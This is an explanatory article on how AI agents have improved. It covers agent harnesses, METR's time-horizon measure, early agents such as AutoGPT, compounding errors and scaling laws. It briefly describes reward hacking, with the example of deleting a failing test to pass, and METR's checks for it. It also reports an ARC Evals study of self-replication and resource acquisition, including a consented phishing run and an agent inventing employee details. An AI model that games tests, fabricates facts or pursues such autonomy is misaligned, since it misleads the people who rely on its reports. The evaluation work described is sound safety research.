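# What drives progress in AI agents: compute, inference methods and standardised data

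## What is an AI agent, and how is its progress measured?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools and responding to the results. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open the files of a broken program, run it, read the error message, change a line and try again until the program works. Most careful measurements of agents use software tasks, partly because a computer can check whether a program does what it should.

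Agents have improved quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with figures from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could complete programming tasks that take a person about two seconds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete tasks that take about twelve hours. Over those seven years, developers used more computation and more reinforcement learning to train models, models used more computation while running and could handle more text, and more shared formats for training data and tools became available. Knowing what an agent consists of and what a figure like "twelve hours" means helps to show which of these changes mattered.

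### The agent loop

A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing automated test in a code repository (the folder that holds a project's source files). The core of the agent is the *model*, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so ordinary software around it, called the *harness* or, by many researchers, the scaffold, does this. The harness passes the model the developer's request and a list of *tools*, such as a command that runs the tests and another that edits a file.

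The model's first output is a *tool call*, a structured request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the result to the text, which shows that one test failed because a function that reads dates returned the wrong month. The next call opens the function's file, and the one after it changes a line. Then the tests run again. The original test now passes but a different one fails, so the model revises its change. Once every test passes, the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, and the harness ends the run. An agent is a model in this loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task ends. The full record of a run, with its alternating actions and results, is called a *trajectory*.

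Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and each model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Every result takes up part of this window, and when long error logs fill it, the harness has to drop or shorten something. The basic harness in METR's first study of the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), offered the model commands in Python and Bash (the language of the command line) and used very simple handling to keep the text within the window. GPT-2's window was too short for even that harness, so the researchers gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks.

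The broken repository, the commands the harness permits and the tests that score the outcome together make up an *environment*, which can be used to evaluate an agent or to train one.

An agent's test score reflects both the model and the setup around it. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how staff try a new model on a separate set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it, and cap the tokens and time of each run. The harness can shift the results a little. In early 2026 METR switched to different evaluation software and ran five models on both the old and new systems. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* attributes to some sensitivity to the harness and its prompts.

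### Training and inference

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a piece of code convincingly, but it has not been trained to complete tasks.

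The model gets that practice in later training. Developers usually begin with worked examples, which for agents can be trajectories of successful runs. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from an automatic check, like the test suite in the example above, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers have used it to produce *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. However, a model can pass a check without doing the intended work, for example by deleting the failing test. This is called *reward hacking*, and it causes problems in evaluation as well as in training.

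*Inference* means running a trained model. The model's parameters no longer change, so an agent can retain what it learns during a run only in its context window or in files it has written. *Inference compute* is the computation used at this stage, and it rises when the model writes a longer chain of thought, takes more steps or makes several attempts.

The drivers of progress affect agents at different stages. Developers use training compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shared data formats matter in later training, when developers want to combine trajectories from many sources. Context handling and tool interfaces operate at inference, mostly in the harness.

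### The 50% time horizon

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark becomes less useful as the leading models approach its highest achievable score. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Moving to a harder benchmark makes progress difficult to track, because no one can say how many points on MMLU equal a point on its successor.

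METR addresses this by expressing difficulty in human working time. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of the first study, uses 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

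To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and paid them bonuses for success and speed. The study used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the rating is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not raise much. Where nobody had produced a usable time, researchers estimated one.

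The ratings are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts four in five individual attempts within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and four in five estimates within a factor of four. Over a range from seconds to a full day of work, errors of that size have little effect on the overall results, but they matter more when comparing two models that perform similarly.

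Next, each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six on METR's current page. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, with automatic flags and human reviewers, and corrects the scores where it finds any. Every attempt then counts as a success or a failure, and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, is fitted to the results by computer. With logarithms to base 2, as in Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it reads:

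P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fit gives each agent a horizon, h, and a number, b, that sets how steeply its probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and that probability is one half.

Suppose an agent has h = 5 hours and b = 0.6. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. At five hours the odds are even. At ten hours they are 0.55 to 1, a success rate of 35%, and at twenty hours the rate is 23%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires halving the five-hour task length ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 times, or dividing it by about five. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour.

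That gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the same calculation to 98% gives a horizon of a little over three minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains.

### The trend from 2019 to mid-2026

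In the March 2025 version of the study, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates and found a doubling every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised version, which adds newer models, has 207 days. In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many that take eight hours or longer. A selection of the estimates:

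| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | METR |
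| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | METR |

The increase from two seconds to twelve hours over seven years is a little over fourteen doublings, or one every six months. METR's fit over the whole period gives a doubling time of 196 days on both the old and the new suite, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

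The pace seems to have picked up, but by how much is less certain than the figures suggest. On the old suite, the doubling times for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 cut the estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise in the runs, and less to the new evaluation software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The long-run rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizons of all the models and leaves the slope about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the same when allowing for errors in the human times, although Nguyen and Fithian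 argue that a tenfold rise means less in some parts of the scale than in others.

Time horizon estimates become very uncertain for the most capable agents, such as Claude Opus 4.6. METR first put that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then at 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first figure to something like eight or twenty hours. The interval extends to 66 hours because estimating a horizon requires tasks that the agent mostly fails, and the suite had almost run out of them. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering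 tasks rated above eight hours. The time ratings are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In its winter *Progress Report* (2026), METR described the suite as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Later trend fits respect that limit. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, excludes every model above it. The limit reflects a shortage of hard tasks and does not indicate that the models have plateaued. They were still improving rapidly, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

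### What a time horizon does not measure

A twelve-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human twelve hours, not to how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look up less. In a long task, as METR uses the term, each step depends on what came before. An example is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

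An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length will often get the same result each time it attempts a particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon on the older suite. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task may well be one that such an agent always completes or one that it never does, and the task's length does not show which.

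The horizon also does not measure how much of a job an agent can do. The people METR timed had little context for each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would. On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task rated at five hours would take an experienced maintainer an hour at most. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, while much real work has neither. METR adds in its note that such tasks resemble the environments in which developers now train models by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to build a gradable test that does not overstate real-world performance.

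The figures are for software and research tasks. Using the same method, METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen, where models had poor perception.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a common measure of broader capability. It uses a statistical model, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The index can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but its points, unlike hours of human work, have no meaning outside the scale.

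## Why did early agent projects fall short?

GPT-4, the strongest model available to agent builders in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes by METR's later measurement. By then people had been trying for years to build agents that could operate a computer. After 2016 they mostly trained neural networks from scratch, by trial and error, on games and web pages. From 2021 they turned to language models, which had already learned from a large part of the internet, and soon steered those models with prompts alone. Both kinds of agent could finish short tasks but almost never finished long ones, though for different reasons.

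### Trial and error from scratch

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform that turned a thousand games, browser tasks and other programs into training environments. An agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could carry its experience from one program to the next and quickly master unfamiliar ones. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016), who worked on the project, took it as a sign that environments and computation would matter more than fixed datasets.

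Universe included 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented the larger platform they belonged to, where agents completed tasks on the web through low-level keyboard and mouse actions.

A network trained this way starts with random parameters, so it acts at random, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that has already been rewarded. OpenAI describes agents that "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials and learn to repeat whatever was rewarded. This works for the video game Pong, where points come often. OpenAI's starter agent learned in an hour to score +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same sped-up version scored −11. But a web form usually gives no reward until every field is right.

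*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) studied a copy of Alaska Airlines' flight search page. The page had more than 200 elements, and a search took at least 11 actions. An agent that picks one of 200 elements at random 11 times has about one chance in 2 × 10²⁵ of producing any particular sequence. More than one sequence works, and the environment gave partial credit, but a random agent's chance of earning any positive reward was still below 10⁻²⁰. At a million attempts a second, the first reward would take more than three million years on average.

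The usual remedy was to have the network copy human demonstrations first and then continue by trial and error. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained this way on ten demonstrations tended to press "Submit" before they had ticked all the boxes, probably because every demonstration contained that action. Others repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box. These agents never succeeded on forms with five to twelve boxes. The researchers achieved an 84% success rate on those forms by using the demonstrations only to narrow the search, so that the agent tried actions of the same general kind as the human's. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) used no human demonstrations. Its agent practised on instructions generated by another program and achieved a 100% success rate on several of the harder World of Bits tasks.

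Researchers could therefore solve the problem of exploration one task at a time, but they could not get an agent to cope with tasks it had not practised. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on forms with at most three boxes to tick, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 100% after training on the full range of up to six. An agent trained to copy demonstrations scored 98% when the instructions named the boxes exactly and 51% when they used synonyms. Such an agent knew only the English it had met in training, and had to learn from rewards what any person already knows when using a web page.

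In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) argues that the main obstacle was this missing prior knowledge. Yao divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, the environment, and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before training. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms and OpenAI added environments, but nearly everyone started from an untrained network. Agents that worked in one domain did not transfer to another, and OpenAI never came close to solving web navigation this way. Language pretraining then supplied the common sense and knowledge of language that the agents had lacked.

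Yao thinks pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and was no better at new ones. People do better at an unfamiliar game because they can reason before acting, for instance that a dungeon is dangerous and a locked chest might hold a weapon. Yao concludes that a model has to reason in words for its prior knowledge to carry over. Yao gave this account in retrospect and helped develop the remedy, but the results on synonyms and longer forms fit it well.

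### From trained browsers to prompted agents

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3, a pretrained model, to a text-only browser with ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it could not write commands in the browser's format, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human choices between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to score answers.

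The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This was a success, but only on one kind of task. The agent could read the web but not change anything on it, and its context was reset at each step, leaving only a short written summary of earlier steps.

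Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *ReAct* that an agent could work without task-specific training. They gave PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, a prompt with one to six worked examples containing thoughts, actions and the results of the actions. A thought adds text that the model can use at the next step, without changing anything in the outside world. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs per type of task reached 37%. In a simulated shop with over a million products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 60% for expert shoppers.

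ReAct's thoughts may have contributed less to its results than they were credited with. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success in ALFWorld to examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test task, and found that small changes to them, such as using synonyms, affected performance. ReAct's developers had also noticed that the model sometimes kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, a fault that became familiar to users of later agents. They counted this repetition among the reasoning errors, which accounted for 47% of the 50 failed attempts they read at answering questions from Wikipedia.

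### AutoGPT's loop and where it broke

Toran Richards published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4, and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI on 2 April. BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One prompt carried out the first item, another used the result to write new items, and a third reordered the list. AutoGPT had more tools and attracted far more attention. It collected 44,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a critical post on the blog of the search software company Jina AI. Both projects used existing models without further training.

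An AutoGPT user first gave the agent a goal. The harness put the goal into a prompt with a list of permitted commands, such as searching the web, editing files and running code, and sent it to GPT-4. The reply had to contain the model's thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. Xiao reproduces a step in which an agent building a to-do-list website with the web framework Vue planned to check for updates first. Under "criticism" it wrote "None", and its command was a Google search for the latest version. The harness then waited for the user to approve the command, approve the next several in advance, or type feedback. After running the command, it saved the result, built a new prompt from the goal, the recent steps and any older material that seemed relevant, and repeated the cycle.

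The harness could act only on replies it could parse. Agents of this type had to answer in JSON, a strict text format for structured data, but little besides the prompt made them do so. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* reproduces the prompt of one AutoGPT implementation, which includes instructions to respond only in JSON and to make sure that Python can parse it. A missing quotation mark or an introductory sentence before the data could prevent the harness from carrying out a sensible command.

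Early agents also had little memory. The standard GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which had to hold the instructions, the history and the reply. AutoGPT stored older steps in a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers and returns the texts most similar to the current one. The most similar texts are not always the most relevant, and if the search missed a decision from twenty steps earlier, the model had no access to it and could lose track of its goal.

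The most common complaint was about loops. Xiao cites users who had left AutoGPT running overnight and found it still stuck in one. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its text, so if the recent history is the same failed command three times, the model is likely to try it again. Yao and colleagues suspected that their own setup made this worse by always choosing the most probable next token. In a chat, the user can notice the repetition and step in, but AutoGPT had only its "criticism" field, which came from the same model that had made the mistake. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) noted that the agent could not tell when it was stuck or off task, and proposed adding a second agent to supervise it.

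AutoGPT was expensive to run because every step sent the accumulated text to GPT-4 again. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumed that each step filled the context window with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of output, which cost $0.288. At 50 steps, which Xiao considered typical of a small task, the total was $14.40. This estimate is high, since early steps do not fill the window. But AutoGPT also could not save a successful series of steps as a program and reuse it, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe had to pay again for a Thanksgiving one.

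### How errors compound

Even an agent that seldom makes mistakes will fail at long tasks if it cannot undo them. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p and that any error ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

and it falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step (p) | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 50 steps |
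|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 61% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right nine times out of ten looks competent over a few steps, but it would complete one of Xiao's 50-step tasks about once in 200 attempts. People who judged the early agents by their demonstrations could therefore easily misjudge how far the agents were from being useful. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so small gains in reliability per step can produce large gains in time horizon.

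The formula assumes that steps fail independently, with the same probability each time (a constant hazard rate), and that the agent cannot recover from a failure. Neither assumption holds exactly. *PotARCin* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, tests in five ways whether a model has grasped a hidden rule. Based on its accuracy on each test, GPT-5.4 would pass all five on 34% of the puzzles if the results were independent, but it did so on 46.6%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 20.1% and 38.6%. The tests are not successive steps, but they illustrate how successes cluster, since a model that has understood a task is likely to get most of it right. Errors cluster too. An agent that has just repeated a failed command is more likely than usual to fail at the next step.

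Recovering from errors makes a bigger difference. If an agent with p = 0.9 notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 7 steps to 69, not counting the steps spent on repairs. The simple formula was a fair approximation for the agents of 2023, which rarely recovered from difficult errors.

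### The first test results

Researchers began to publish benchmarks for language-model agents in the summer of 2023. WebArena tested agents on tasks in working copies of websites from four common domains. The best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of the tasks, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), while people completed 78%. AgentBench tested models in eight environments but had no overall human score for comparison. GPT-4 ranked first and completed 42% of the tasks that used a Linux command line.

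Two benchmarks from the autumn were harder still. GAIA consists of questions that are simple for a person with a web browser but take several steps to answer. People got 92% of them right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects and checks the model's changes with the projects' own tests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out some files for it, and it had to write the whole change in one attempt without running anything, so it was not working as an agent.

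The most informative test was small. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave twelve tasks to four agents. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, which later became METR, and wanted to know whether an agent could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system, and the hardest included fine-tuning a language model to handle longer texts. Each agent tried each task once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. The published results give the agents only numbers, but the descriptions of their runs make it possible to match them:

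| Agent | Model | Context window | Harness | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4 | 32,000 tokens | command line only | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | pre-release GPT-4 | about 6,000 words | command line, browser, sub-agents | 1 of 12 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4 | 32,000 tokens | command line, browser, sub-agents | 4 of 12 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | 100,000 tokens | command line, browser, sub-agents | 2 of 12 |

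The agents often made plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but they did not overcome the difficulties in complex tasks. In one test, GPT-4-delegate had to carry out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. It took more than a hundred actions. It did not mention the student's university when it handed the research to a sub-agent, which then looked up a different person with the same name. It built an unconvincing copy of a login page from its own summary of the real one. Finally, it got stuck signing up for web hosting, repeatedly clicking the wrong element.

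Other runs failed in simpler ways. One agent concluded that its credentials for a telephone service were invalid, although two others used theirs successfully. On another task, the same agent invented the names and email addresses of a company's new employees. One of the four agents got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it did not complete.

### What could developers have fixed in 2023?

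*On AutoGPT*, a commentary on the project, predicted that such experiments would soon show which problems were hard for the model and which only needed better scaffolding. In hindsight, early agent projects fell short because of the interface, the method used at run time, the training data and the model itself. Of these, developers could have done the most to improve the interface.

Ordinary programming was enough to deal with malformed commands and endless loops. A harness can check each reply, return a clear error message, count repeated commands and stop when a budget runs out. WebGPT had capped its runs at 100 actions in 2021. Some developers still leave such limits out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them that could cause endless loops. Limits save money, but they don't help an agent complete its task. Better tools can,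 as the coding agent SWE-agent showed in 2024. In the ARC Evals test, GPT-4 completed two of twelve tasks with a bare command line and four when it also had a browser and sub-agents. With one attempt per task, the difference could be partly luck, and GPT-4 still failed eight tasks with the richer harness.

Methods for using more computation at run time also existed, but most users could not afford them. Nakano and colleagues found that human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. At Xiao's prices, 64 attempts at one small AutoGPT task would have cost more than $900, and AutoGPT had no scoring model to pick the best attempt. More random sampling settings would have been cheaper to try. Kinniment and colleagues ran all their agents at the least random setting so that others could reproduce the results, and thought that a small change to this setting might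 affect the loops.

AI companies, unlike hobbyists, could have addressed the shortage of training data. WebGPT had shown that a few thousand demonstrations could teach a model to use a browser. In the ReAct study, an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model trained on 3,000 successful runs answered questions better than a 62-billion-parameter version did with any of the prompting methods tested. AutoGPT's developers could change GPT-4's prompt but not its parameters, and there was no large collection of agent runs covering many kinds of task. In the ARC Evals test, GPT-4-early-delegate completed one task and GPT-4-delegate completed four, with nearly the same harness. GPT-4-delegate used the release version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. That training may have helped, as may the model's longer context window.

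The remaining failures came from the model's own errors. A retry limit would not have shown an agent that its credentials were valid or that it was researching the wrong person. A longer context window did not solve the problem either. Claude-assistant had the longest of the four agents and completed two tasks, though the comparison is loose because it used a different model. The agents needed to make fewer errors per step and get better at noticing and diagnosing the ones they made, and in 2023 it was unclear whether larger models would do so. Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks improves steadily with scale, and they thought the loops in particular were unlikely to improve predictably as models grew.

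## What did more training compute change?

In 2023, the standard way to get a better language model was to train a larger one on more text. Larger models made fewer errors at each step, which helped agents, but they still tended to repeat their mistakes, the problem that had stalled AutoGPT. Between 2023 and late 2025, agents improved greatly even though the pretraining of their underlying models hardly improved, at least at OpenAI.

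### Counting the operations

Pretraining compute is easy to estimate. For each token it reads, a model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. Compute for reinforcement learning is additional to this estimate.

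### How loss falls with scale

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later co-founders of Anthropic, found that loss falls as a power law when parameters, data and compute grow. DeepMind researchers fitted a widely used version in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

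The 1.69 is the loss from the part of text that no model could predict. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the last one by about 18%.

For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 (parameters) + 0.25 (data) = 2.00, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right token was about 13.5%. The data term is four times the size of the parameter term, so GPT-3 was short of text rather than parameters. With ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, the loss would be 1.91. Another factor of ten would bring it to 1.85. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

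In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic increased training compute a thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and its models' loss on held-out data fell by about a third, from 0.890 to 0.587 bits per byte of text. The loss at a given amount of compute also depends on the training recipe. By Magic's comparison, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro used 127 times as much compute as Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss.

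### From lower loss to longer tasks

The drop from 2.00 to 1.91 with ten times the compute is an average over all tokens. Most tokens are easy, such as the closing bracket of a line of code, and small models already predict them well, so the remaining gains are mostly on harder ones. Predicting the next line of a terminal log requires knowing what a command prints when it fails, and predicting the end of a forum answer may require knowing which setting fixes the error. An agent needs the same knowledge to choose its next command or guess what a button on a web page will do. Rarely used options and obscure error messages appear only a few times in the training text, and larger models retain more of them.

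Loss is an imperfect predictor of an agent's reliability because it weighs every token equally, whereas a single wrong token, for instance in a file name, can make a run fail.

Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a model complete much longer tasks, because errors compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the simple formula for compounding errors to calculate how the success rate per step must change if the number of steps completed half the time is to keep doubling. It has to rise from 98.9% for 64 steps to 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256, so each doubling takes about half the improvement of the one before. On a benchmark of single steps, such a series of models would appear to have stalled. A steady doubling of time horizons is therefore compatible with diminishing returns on loss, although the arithmetic does not show that one caused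 the other.

### Measuring execution on its own

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models carry out more steps. This is hard to tell from an ordinary task, since a larger model may also know more or plan better. They removed both advantages by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the model receives *river* (−17), *house* (42) and *chair* (8) in that order, the correct totals are −17, 25 and 33. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. They also recorded how long the model went without a mistake.

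The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

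Within each family, larger models lasted considerably longer, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. The researchers did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes per family. They had not expected size to matter much on a task that needs no outside knowledge and that most of the models could do perfectly once. Larger models may last longer because they contain several circuits for the same operation, whose errors partly cancel. Taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model did not reproduce the gain.

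#### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy per turn also declined over the run, which the simple formula does not allow for. The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

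When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. This effect shrank as models got larger and nearly vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the most plausible way, and after a column of wrong sums, that is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, including patterns of errors.

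A bigger GPT-4 would have made fewer initial mistakes in AutoGPT, but after a few mistakes it might have become just as stuck. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic settings, including ALFWorld and GAIA.

#### Reasoning before the answer

Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. The training may have shifted them from continuing the text to producing correct answers. Or they may have benefited from starting each turn afresh, since the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns and they did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting the history helped the ordinary models too, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

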